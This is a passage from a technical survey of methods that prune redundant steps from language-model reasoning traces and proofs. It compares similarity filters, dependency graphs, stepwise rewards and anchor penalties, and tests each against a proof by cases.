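- proofs with a missing case, and "without loss of generality" claims that omit essential cases
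- proofs that show $A\Rightarrow B$ when the problem needs $B\Rightarrow A$
- inductions without a proven base case
- uses of a theorem without a check of its conditions
- results proved for special cases but stated in general
- phrases such as "the argument extends" without a proof.

Nearly every pattern in the earlier table appears here. One prompt is especially strict about number theory and combinatorics, where one missing case is enough to reject a proof. These instructions helped models grade well, but they are not any competition's official rules.

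Other standards allow more omissions. Another of Naik and colleagues' prompts accepts small gaps that a reader can trivially fill. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) counts a missing justification as a genuine gap only if a little work cannot repair it. Leaving out $n=3k+2$ is then a minor fault, since one line of algebra fills the gap, but leaving out $n=3k$ in a proof of the false claim is fatal, because no correct line could fill it. The two omissions look the same in the shortened text, so the grader has to do the missing calculation to tell them apart.

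Automatic graders often accept incorrect steps, including ones that omit a necessary case. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a proof that split a problem into cases for odd and even integers $m$, but covered only the odd case. The human annotators noticed the omission, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, acting as the grader, accepted the step. Across the benchmark, that model recognised 97% of correct steps but only 37% of incorrect ones. GPT-5, the best model tested, caught 79% of the incorrect steps. Newer models are probably better.

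Naik and colleagues found a related failure in GPT-OSS-120B. With a general grading prompt, the model filled in a core missing justification and let the proof pass. A prompt that asked it to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needed repairs, exposed the incomplete case analysis. Using a language model to grade filtered proofs therefore risks underestimating the damage, since the grader may silently restore steps the filter removed.

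### Nobody seems to have measured false flags in proofs

No published study appears to have measured how often a similarity detector flags necessary steps in written or formal proofs. The examples in the tables above are constructed. The tests of altered competition problems suggest that such errors are likely, but they used whole problem statements, so they cannot give an error rate for proof steps.

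The closest measurements come from other kinds of text. PUMA's detector wrongly flagged about 6% of new steps, and human annotators rejected 38% of the flags from the detector that Li and colleagues tested. False flags could also explain part of the accuracy lost with PUMA's longest lookback and with Zhen and colleagues' similarity penalty, but neither experiment identified which necessary steps were missing. *PRMBench* (2025) has models score every step for redundancy, from −1 for a critical step to +1 for one that can be omitted. But it uses worked solutions, and according to Pandit and colleagues, a language model inserted the errors into them.

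One documented misclassification resembles a false flag. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and checks them step by step, skipping steps that it classifies as repeating something already known. In one case, it put an incorrect step in this category, so the error got through without being checked in Lean. The system doesn't use embedding similarity, and a single case can't show how often such mistakes happen.

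Developers who remove duplicate problems from training data face the same trade-off. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) embedded problem statements and removed those that were too similar to others. It set the similarity threshold at 0.75 after a small test that weighed distinct problems wrongly flagged against duplicates missed. A false flag here removes one training problem, which is much less serious than losing one case of a proof.

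Formal proofs would be good for measuring the error rate, because Lean can check whether a proof still works without a given step. Existing studies show that such proofs contain plenty that can be removed. The prover in *NanoProof* (2026) deletes commands from its finished proofs and reruns the rest. In one training run, it could simplify 59% of the proofs that had more than one command.

Little of the removable material comes from near-duplicates, at least in the largest set of edits. *LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) collected 33,286 distinct edits that shortened Lean proofs and that Lean accepted. Deletions of unused or ineffective material made up 51.6%, shorter commands 47.6%, and merges of nearly identical facts only 0.8%. The program merged facts only if doing so saved space and met a further condition, so 0.8% is not the share of similar steps in the proofs. Still, it suggests that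 similarity is not the main sign of waste in this kind of text.

AI-written proofs do contain unnecessary repetition. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib, Lean's main library, which people wrote. He estimated how much shorter each proof could be if it proved every repeated piece once and reused it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible reduction in length, and Mathlib's achieved 73%. Part of the gap comes from automated commands, but among proofs that use none, the figures were still 55% and 86%.

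The remedy for this kind of repetition is to share the common part of the argument. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) gives its AI agent the rule that, when several branches repeat an argument, it should prove the argument once as a lemma (a smaller result used within a proof) and apply it in each branch. In the divisibility example, the lemma would be

$$(3k+r)^2-1=3(3k^2+2kr)+(r^2-1).$$

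Only $r^2-1$ now matters. It is −1 for $r=0$, 0 for $r=1$ and 3 for $r=2$, so 3 divides it only in the last two cases. The proof is much shorter but still needs all three checks, which are now even more similar to each other.

Case work is sometimes unnecessary. *Lean Refactor* (2026) describes proofs that test many values to find a specific number, although the goal is just a shifted version of a known fact. That fact guarantees that a suitable number exists, so the proof can use the number without calculating it. The paper warns that the proof needs the original derivation if the goal depends on the specific value. Whether similar calculations are redundant therefore depends on the goal.

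Even logically equivalent statements are not always redundant. *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search* (2026) searched 286,264 theorem statements from Lean's libraries and found 7,525 groups of duplicates, containing 15,834 statements. Counting one statement per group as the original leaves 8,309 extras, but the study counted only 1,747 redundant proofs. It classified 874 of those as deliberate duplicates and the other 873 as candidates for removal. Many of the remaining extras are probably aliases and automatically generated variants, which the corpus includes. These numbers don't transfer to steps within a proof, because they count whole theorems in a library, where it can be convenient to keep two forms of the same fact.

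### When a flag leads to a check

A necessary step wrongly flagged as redundant is lost if the system deletes every flagged step, but it can survive if the flag only triggers a check. The Lean tool *AXLE* (2026) removes proof steps that appear unused, then undoes the change if it causes an error. A false flag there uses some computing time but leaves the proof intact.

Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Par for the Proof*, show how much proofs can be shortened when every change is checked. They had an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, propose shorter versions of 60 Lean proofs, and a separate program then tried merging identical branches and deleting steps. They kept only versions that Lean accepted, and the total length fell from 85,453 tokens to 11,356. Of the model's 13,429 proposals, 38% failed, so a system that trusted them without checking would have broken many proofs. Some of the shortening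 comes from commands that make Lean find part of the argument itself, which shortens the text even though Lean still checks every case.

Proofs in ordinary language have no equally reliable check, and PUMA's trial answers give little protection against deleting a necessary step when the question already states the conclusion. A model could instead be required to give a reason for each deletion. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) requires this of a model that prunes proofs about computer programs. The model removes one assertion, for example, because earlier conditions in the program already guarantee it. That reason would not justify deleting the case $n=3k$, because the other two cases don't imply it.

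Sun's proof checker rechecks each step it flags as flawed before rejecting a proof, but it can still reject valid proofs. On 21 research-level proofs, it rejected all ten invalid ones but accepted only eight of the 11 valid ones. A simpler baseline that checked proofs one sentence at a time accepted nine of the valid proofs and rejected nine of the invalid ones. The sample is tiny and the two systems differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't show whether rechecking helps.

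Task-specific training can prevent some false flags. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, the instructions for generating PUMA's artificial examples describe redundant self-checking as self-checking "without new insight". A detector trained on consistent labels of this kind could learn that a changed result often matters more than familiar wording. The earlier experiments with altered competition problems also showed that training can make an embedding model much more sensitive to small changes in a formula.

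Labeling steps consistently is difficult, though. *CoTJudger* instructs its language model to treat a minor modification of an earlier step as redundant if it leaves the core logic unchanged, and a step with a new intermediate result as probably not redundant. The case $n=3k+2$ fits both descriptions, since it applies the same logic as $n=3k+1$ to different integers. Two careful annotators could label it differently, and a detector trained on their labels would learn the inconsistency.

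Labels based on a step's function may work better. *SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song et al., 2026) uses separate labels for case analysis, rechecking, backtracking after an error, and literal repetition. Four of the researchers labelled 1,598 passages from 48 traces, taking the surrounding text into account and settling disagreements by discussion. The best of six language models matched their labels with an F1 score of 77%, a measure that penalises both wrong and missing labels. This suggests that models can learn much of the distinction, but they would still make many errors over a long proof. Even with better labels, a detector would need the assumptions in force at each step as well as the step itself, for example by embedding "Let $n=3k+2$" together with the conclusion that follows from it.

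## Tests of what a step contributes

Similarity can flag necessary steps as redundant and miss reworded repeats, so several methods test a step's contribution more directly. They check whether the step reaches a new conclusion, whether later steps use it, or whether it makes the correct answer more likely.

The divisibility example is a good test of these methods. Proving that 3 divides $n^2-1$ whenever 3 does not divide $n$ requires both the case $n=3k+1$ and the case $n=3k+2$, while refuting the claim that 3 divides $n^2-1$ for every $n$ requires only the case $n=3k$. The papers on these methods give no error rates for proofs by cases, so the methods' rules are the best guide to how they would treat such a proof.

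### Comparing conclusions

*EvoThink* (Dai, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of steps instead of their wording. A reasoning model divides its own trace into units. Each unit begins where the model starts a new attempt, often with "wait" or "alternatively", and ends at a local conclusion, such as an intermediate claim or a tentative answer. The model then deletes any unit that reaches the same local conclusion as the one before it.

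This rule handles rechecks well. It keeps a second calculation that changes the answer to $17\times24$ from 398 to 408, because the conclusion is new, and removes one that confirms 408. It would also remove reworded repeats, however different they look. In R1's trace for 2 plus 3, these include the passages with fingers, a number line and fruit, which all end at 5.

In the refutation, the case $n=3k$ stays because it alone concludes that 3 does not divide $n^2-1$. In the proof, the model will delete the second case if it records both conclusions as "3 divides $n^2-1$", but it will keep both cases if it includes the assumption, as in "3 divides $n^2-1$ when $n=3k+2$". Both cases may also fall within a single unit, which the rule would leave alone.

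The rule compares only neighbouring units, so a model that alternates between two wrong answers can repeat itself indefinitely without the rule removing any units.

To train the model with this rule, Dai and colleagues fine-tune it on 100 of its own shortened traces, generate new traces, and repeat until a round shortens them by 10% or less. The process took about five rounds on MATH and does not require correct answers. The table gives the results of this stage alone for two of the three models.

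| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, MATH-500 | 80.3% → 80.2% | 3,171 → 1,861 | 41% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.2% → 26.7% | 6,436 → 4,321 | 33% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 30.8% → 26.7% | 8,282 → 5,470 | 34% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 87.6% → 86.0% | 4,289 → 2,406 | 44% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 46.7% → 50.8% | 7,290 → 6,225 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 33.3% → 35.8% | 8,749 → 6,224 | 29% |

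The savings are large for so little training data. Each AIME accuracy comes from 240 responses, and some rose while others fell, so those changes could be chance. The starting scores also look low compared with the 41.1% that Zhen and colleagues measured for DeepScaleR on AIME 2024.

A second training stage raised accuracy further, but it needs correct answers and teaches the model to recover from mistakes, so the gain doesn't test the deletion rule. Dai and colleagues don't report how often the rule removes a unit that the argument needs. This omission matters most for the two smaller models, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters has to find the units, extract their conclusions and compare them.

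### Finding the shortest path to the answer

*CoTJudger* turns a trace into a graph (a set of points joined by arrows) and looks for the shortest route from the question to the correct answer. It first splits the trace at line breaks. GPT-5 then adjusts the steps, labels what each one does, finds the steps that state an answer and checks those answers against the correct one.

Each step gets an arrow to the next, and shortcuts bypass material that the answer may not need:

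- If a step confirms an earlier one, a shortcut skips the confirmation.
- If a step corrects an earlier one, a shortcut skips the error and everything built on it.
- If a step tries a different approach, a shortcut skips the first approach.
- If a step repeats an earlier one, the two become a single point in the graph.

A program lists the routes from shortest to longest, and GPT-5 reads them in that order until it finds one from which the answer follows. The redundancy ratio is the share of steps that are not on that route.

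The team applied this to 21 models on 896 questions each. The ratio averaged 78% for R1, 87% for Qwen3-Max, 34% for GPT-OSS-120B and 33% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini figure is doubtful. That model used about as many tokens as R1 but had only 11 steps per trace, compared with R1's 150, so the graph probably represents a summary of its reasoning.

The GPT-5 stages gave consistent results 92% to 96% of the time across three complete runs on the same traces. This shows that the labels are stable but doesn't establish that they are correct. The team also had GPT-5 rewrite each shortest route without its final answer and gave it back to the original model, which kept its accuracy in 95.1% of cases. However, a model that could solve the question without the route would also pass this test.

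A proof by cases shows how one wrong label can do damage. Suppose a trace has these six steps:

1. Split into $n=3k+1$ and $n=3k+2$.
2. Calculate $n^2-1$ for $n=3k+1$.
3. So 3 divides $n^2-1$.
4. Calculate $n^2-1$ for $n=3k+2$.
5. So 3 divides $n^2-1$.
6. The claim is proved.

If GPT-5 treats every step as new, the only route runs through all six steps and keeps both cases. Step 5 matches step 3 word for word, and if GPT-5 labels it a repeat, the two steps become one point that leads directly to step 6. The shortest route is then 1, 2, 3, 6, which leaves out the second case.

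GPT-5 should reject this route when it checks whether the conclusion follows. But it is instructed to ignore choppy transitions and accept a route whose content "essentially leads to its final answer". If it rejects the route, a search that visits each point only once can't find another, because step 4 leads back to the merged point.

This error is less likely because *CoTJudger* includes an instruction that a step with a new intermediate result is probably not redundant. A different error is still possible because GPT-5 could label the second case a different approach, and the shortcut would then skip the first case.

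The method is also expensive. It calls GPT-5 several times per trace, plus once for every step that checks, corrects or departs from an earlier one, and it needs the correct answer. These requirements make it suitable for comparing models, but not for deciding when a model in use should stop reasoning.

### Recording which steps rest on which

The arrows in *CoTJudger* mostly follow the order of the text. A graph of logical dependence instead links each step to its "parents", the earlier steps it relies on. In *DAG-Math*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2025) have models write solutions in this form, with a justification, the numbers of the parents and a conclusion for every step. For example, in a problem about the equation $2\log(x-1)=\log k$, one step is that $\log(x-1)$ requires $x>1$, and step 1, the equation, is listed as its parent.

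A solution is "logically closed" if some later step uses every step except the final answer:

$$\text{number of steps that name } v \text{ as a parent}\ \ge 1\quad\text{for every non-final step } v$$

The perfect reasoning rate is the share of solutions that are both closed and correct. On AIME 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking mode off was correct on 52.4% of attempts, but its perfect reasoning rate was only 17.0%. With thinking on, the figures were 64.0% and 35.9%. Both figures apply to the model's final solution, not its trace, which Zhang and colleagues expect to contain dead ends.

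The measure is strict because a single unused step disqualifies a whole solution. If each step has a 3% chance of going unused, independently of the others, a 16-step solution has no unused steps 61% of the time, and a 30-step solution 40% of the time. Correct solutions averaged 16 steps for GPT-4.1 and 30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This effect of length may partly explain why the five models tested differed widely in accuracy but had similar perfect reasoning rates.

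A graph like this suits a proof by cases. The final step of the divisibility proof relies on both cases, so it should have both as parents, and each then counts as used however similar they look. But this depends entirely on the links, so if the model lists only the second case as a parent, the first looks redundant.

Closure also fails to detect two problems. The first is a missing case, since the remaining steps may all be used. The second is repetition in a chain. If step 2 restates step 1, step 3 restates step 2, and the conclusion cites step 3, every step counts as used.

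Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the links are reliable. A related score, which allows some unused steps, stayed between 23.8% and 25.5% when different models extracted the graph, though the models could produce similar averages and still disagree on individual links. People also checked 50 graphs from a separate collection of 2,894 and approved 49. That collection contains only graphs that were already closed and had the correct answer, so the check gives little evidence about missing links in ordinary solutions.

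### Measuring progress towards the answer

A third approach asks how much a step raises the probability of the correct answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, build a training method called SWAP on this idea. They cut each trace into at most 25 steps of roughly 350 tokens or more. After step $k$, they compute the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer $a^*$, averaged over the answer's tokens:

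$$\ell_k=\frac{1}{|a^*|}\log p(a^*\mid \text{question, steps }1,\dots,k)$$

A step earns credit only if it raises this value above every earlier level, including the level $\ell_0$ before any reasoning:

$$\Delta_k=\max\Big(0,\ \ell_k-\max_{j<k}\ell_j\Big)$$

The method also penalises length. If a response has $L$ tokens and the median correct response to the same question has $L_{\text{target}}$, a response longer than the target gets a total penalty of

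$$P=\lambda\,\frac{L-L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}$$

Each step bears a share $w_k$ of it, and the shares are largest for steps that did least to raise the probability:

$$w_k\propto e^{-(\ell_k-\ell_{k-1})/\tau},\qquad r_k=\Delta_k-P\,w_k$$

The step rewards $r_k$ affect training only when the final answer is correct.

The proof by cases exposes a weakness. Suppose the question is whether 3 divides $n^2-1$ whenever 3 does not divide $n$, each part of the proof is one step, and $\tau=0.1$. The probabilities in this example are invented.

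| Step | Probability of "true" afterwards | Credit $\Delta_k$ | Share of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 0.80 | – | – |
| Splits into two cases | 0.85 | 0.06 | 19% |
| Case $n=3k+1$ | 0.95 | 0.11 | 11% |
| Case $n=3k+2$ | 0.95 | 0 | 35% |
| Rechecks the case $n=3k+1$ | 0.95 | 0 | 35% |

The second case completes the proof, but it gets the same score as the pointless recheck because the model had already assigned the answer a probability close to 1. The problem is worse when the question states the result to be proved, because the answer is then given before the first step.

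The method does much better on the refutation. Suppose the probability of "false" starts at 0.60, falls to 0.45 and 0.30 as the first two cases succeed, and jumps to 0.99 when $n=3k$ fails. The method gives credit, about 0.50, only to the last case, which is the only one needed for the refutation.

Li and colleagues tested the scores on 570 correct traces by deleting one late step from each and having the model write the rest again. Accuracy fell by 11.6 points when the deleted step had a high score, 5.5 when they picked it at random and 1.3 when it had a low score. This is good evidence that the scores identify steps that matter for the answer, but it doesn't show which steps a proof would need.

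An experiment with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B shows what the scores add to training. The figures are averages over six benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| Rewards for answers and steps, no length penalty | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| The same, with the penalty spread evenly over steps | 46.3% | 5,499 |
| The same, with larger penalties for low-scoring steps | 46.5% | 4,367 |

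Most of the accuracy gain came before any length penalty was added. Directing the penalty at low-scoring steps saved another fifth of the tokens at about the same accuracy, and this saving is the fairest measure of what the scores contribute. On Qwen3-14B, ordinary GRPO training raised accuracy from 75.9% to 77.4%, while SWAP reached 77.6% using 4,324 tokens, compared with 6,975 for GRPO.

Accuracy also depends on how the program divides the trace into steps. On MATH-500, it was 79.3% when each step was a single sentence and 86.5% when each step was a 350-token piece. A single sentence may change the answer's probability very little even when the passage it belongs to is essential.

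Computing the scores requires the correct answer, so they work in training but can't flag steps in a response to a new question. With 16 responses per question and up to 25 steps each, the program may have to score the answer up to about 400 times per question. Each scoring takes little compute because the model only has to read a short answer. The trained model runs without any extra checks.

Yue, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, reward steps according to how well the model performs from the intermediate states of a trace. A second case that leaves performance unchanged would probably get no reward under this method too. They report much shorter output with the same performance on mathematics benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and 2025.

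### Penalising only what follows the answer

A method that scores every step can make an error at each one. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, avoid most of these errors by finding a single point in the trace, which they call the reasoning anchor. It is the end of the sentence where the model's final answer first appears. Their training method penalises only the text after the anchor, so the derivation before it is not penalised, however repetitive it looks.

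This resembles the post-answer penalty in *Reconsidering Overthinking*, but the anchor marks the model's own answer, whether right or wrong. That makes sense because models also keep reasoning at length after wrong answers. In traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the text after the anchor made up 39.8% of the reasoning when the answer was correct and 42.5% when it was wrong. On MATH-500, the same model's first complete answer matched its final one 95.8% of the time, so the later checks rarely changed the answer.

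The anchor can be hard to find because the answer may appear earlier by coincidence, for example as a number in the question. One version of the method uses rules to find a sentence that contains the answer and either has a concluding word such as "so" or comes just before a check. The other uses a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B model, which picked exactly the right sentence in 66.4% of 500 hand-checked traces. Four-fifths of its errors were only slightly off, so the anchor was clearly misplaced in about 7% of traces.

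Chang and colleagues report that training made a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses 52.8% shorter and improved its accuracy by 16.3%. A 7-billion-parameter model's responses became 56.7% shorter, and its accuracy improved by 11.5%. Some of the accuracy gain may come from finishing within the token limit. When the smaller model ran out of its 8,192 tokens before it finished reasoning, its trace already contained the correct answer in 23% of cases, averaged over four benchmarks.

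Whether the anchor protects a proof by cases depends on when the answer appears. If the answer is a total over several cases, the model can usually state it only after working through them all, so every case comes before the anchor. But in many competition problems, the answer is the largest number with some property. A model may guess 12 from a few examples, write "So the answer is probably 12. Let me check the other cases", and only then prove that nothing larger works. The anchor then falls at the guess, so the penalty applies to the whole proof.

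### Merging equivalent steps across solutions

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) return to embeddings in *ChainPrune*, but use them to compare different solutions to the same problem. They sample 16 solutions, take the shortest as the trunk of a tree and try to attach the others to it. When a step in another solution has a high cosine similarity to a step already in the tree, the program swaps the two and measures the model's uncertainty about the text. If the uncertainty rises by no more than a small tolerance, the program attaches the rest of that solution at that point.

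The tree then contains combined solutions that may be shorter than any of the originals. The researchers pick a short one with the correct answer and train the model to prefer it to long or wrong solutions.

Checking uncertainty is a sensible guard against steps that look alike but differ in logic. It can't catch every mistake, though, because a model may be just as confident in a wrong step. And even a correct match can break a proof. Suppose two solutions handle the cases in opposite orders:

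| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Proves the case $n=3k+1$ | Proves the case $n=3k+2$, in unusual wording |
| Second step | Proves the case $n=3k+2$ | Proves the case $n=3k+1$ |
| Third step | Concludes that the claim holds | Concludes that the claim holds |

Solution A is the trunk. The program finds no match for B's first step because of its wording, but it matches B's second step to A's first. It then attaches B's conclusion, the only step left, directly after A's first step. The combined solution contains a proof of only one case, followed by the conclusion that the claim is proved. The method would choose this solution as the example to learn from because its answer is correct and it is the shortest in the tree.

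The match was right, since both steps prove the same case, but B's conclusion also relied on B's first step, which the merge left out. The uncertainty check doesn't catch this because it makes the swap inside solution B, where the other case is still present. Pan and colleagues justify merging by observing that the model's attention after a matched step falls mainly on recent text, but a proof's conclusion can depend on a case from much earlier.

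Across five benchmarks, ChainPrune reduced tokens by 28.1% and steps by 26.8% without losing accuracy. Merging seems to contribute only a small part of this. Another version of the training used the same loss but chose the shortest correct sample, with no merging. On MATH-500, this version reduced R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's tokens per correct response from 3,709 to 2,373, and ChainPrune reduced them to 2,170. On AIME 2024, the model used 6,077 tokens per correct response without merging and 5,688 with ChainPrune. Accuracy without merging was 92.8% on MATH-500 and 55.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 93.0% and 58.3% for ChainPrune.

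Pan and colleagues also had three language models vote on each step's quality, and people reviewed cases of strong disagreement. After training, the number of redundant steps on MATH-500 fell 66%, from 132 to 45, but the traces also had half as many steps. If both counts cover the same number of responses, the share of steps that were redundant fell by only about 30%.

### Evaluators that miss valid but unnecessary steps

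Several of these methods rely on a model to recognise an unnecessary step. *Valid ≠ Necessary* tests how well existing evaluators do this. Its benchmark, RIV-GSM8K, takes 7,473 worked solutions to grade-school problems and inserts one of five kinds of waste into each. If a step calculates that ten adults at $8 each pay $80, the insertion could be:

- an exact copy
- a paraphrase
- a breakdown of the multiplication into tiny steps, which replaces the original
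- a circular check, which divides 80 by 10 and multiplies it back
- a true but irrelevant remark about how the adults chose to spend their money.

GPT-4o wrote all of these except the copies. In a check of 30 examples of each kind it wrote, almost all the irrelevant remarks and circular checks were valid, but four of the 30 breakdowns were faulty.

Most of the evaluators are process reward models, which score whether each step of a solution is correct. The table shows the share of inserted steps that the evaluators accepted (lower is better) and the share of original steps they kept.

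| Evaluator | Copy | Paraphrase | Breakdown | Circular check | Irrelevant remark | Original steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-34B | 78% | 73% | 76% | 38% | 3% | 91–96% |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 86% | 89% | 82% | 91% | 85% | 87–93% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 84% | 89% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 95–96% |
| CAID | 0% | 2% | 20% | 2% | 16% | 48–58% |

ThinkPRM and the Qwen model treat the inserted steps almost like the originals, as expected, since both are designed to find errors and these steps contain none. ReasonEval's failure is more telling because it scores redundancy separately and still fails to flag about three-quarters of the exact copies.

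CAID, the paper's own method, deletes a step if the step's embedding has a similarity above 0.85 to the previous step's or below 0.25 to the question's. It marks a step for merging if the text is very predictable for its length or barely changes the embedding of the solution so far. CAID's perfect score on copies is automatic, since a copy placed right after its original has a similarity of 1. CAID also flags about half of the original steps, nearly always for merging rather than deletion.

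Deleting the steps that barely changed the embedding lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.0% to 76.7%. When a language model instead merged such steps into more compact ones, with safeguards against merging too much, accuracy was 81.1% and the solutions were 31% shorter.

In one of these tests, deleting only the steps above the 0.85 similarity threshold removed 15% of steps and raised accuracy to 84.5%, whereas deleting 30% of steps at random lowered it to 76.9%. So on easy word problems, a strict similarity filter can remove steps without lowering accuracy. However, the model could work out the answer again from the shortened solution, which could have repaired some bad deletions and may explain the gain.

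CAID applies its two remedies the wrong way round in a proof by cases. If two cases have moderately similar wording, they may go to the rewriter, which can combine them into one sentence that covers both. The program deletes the second case when the wording is nearly identical, because the similarity then exceeds the threshold.
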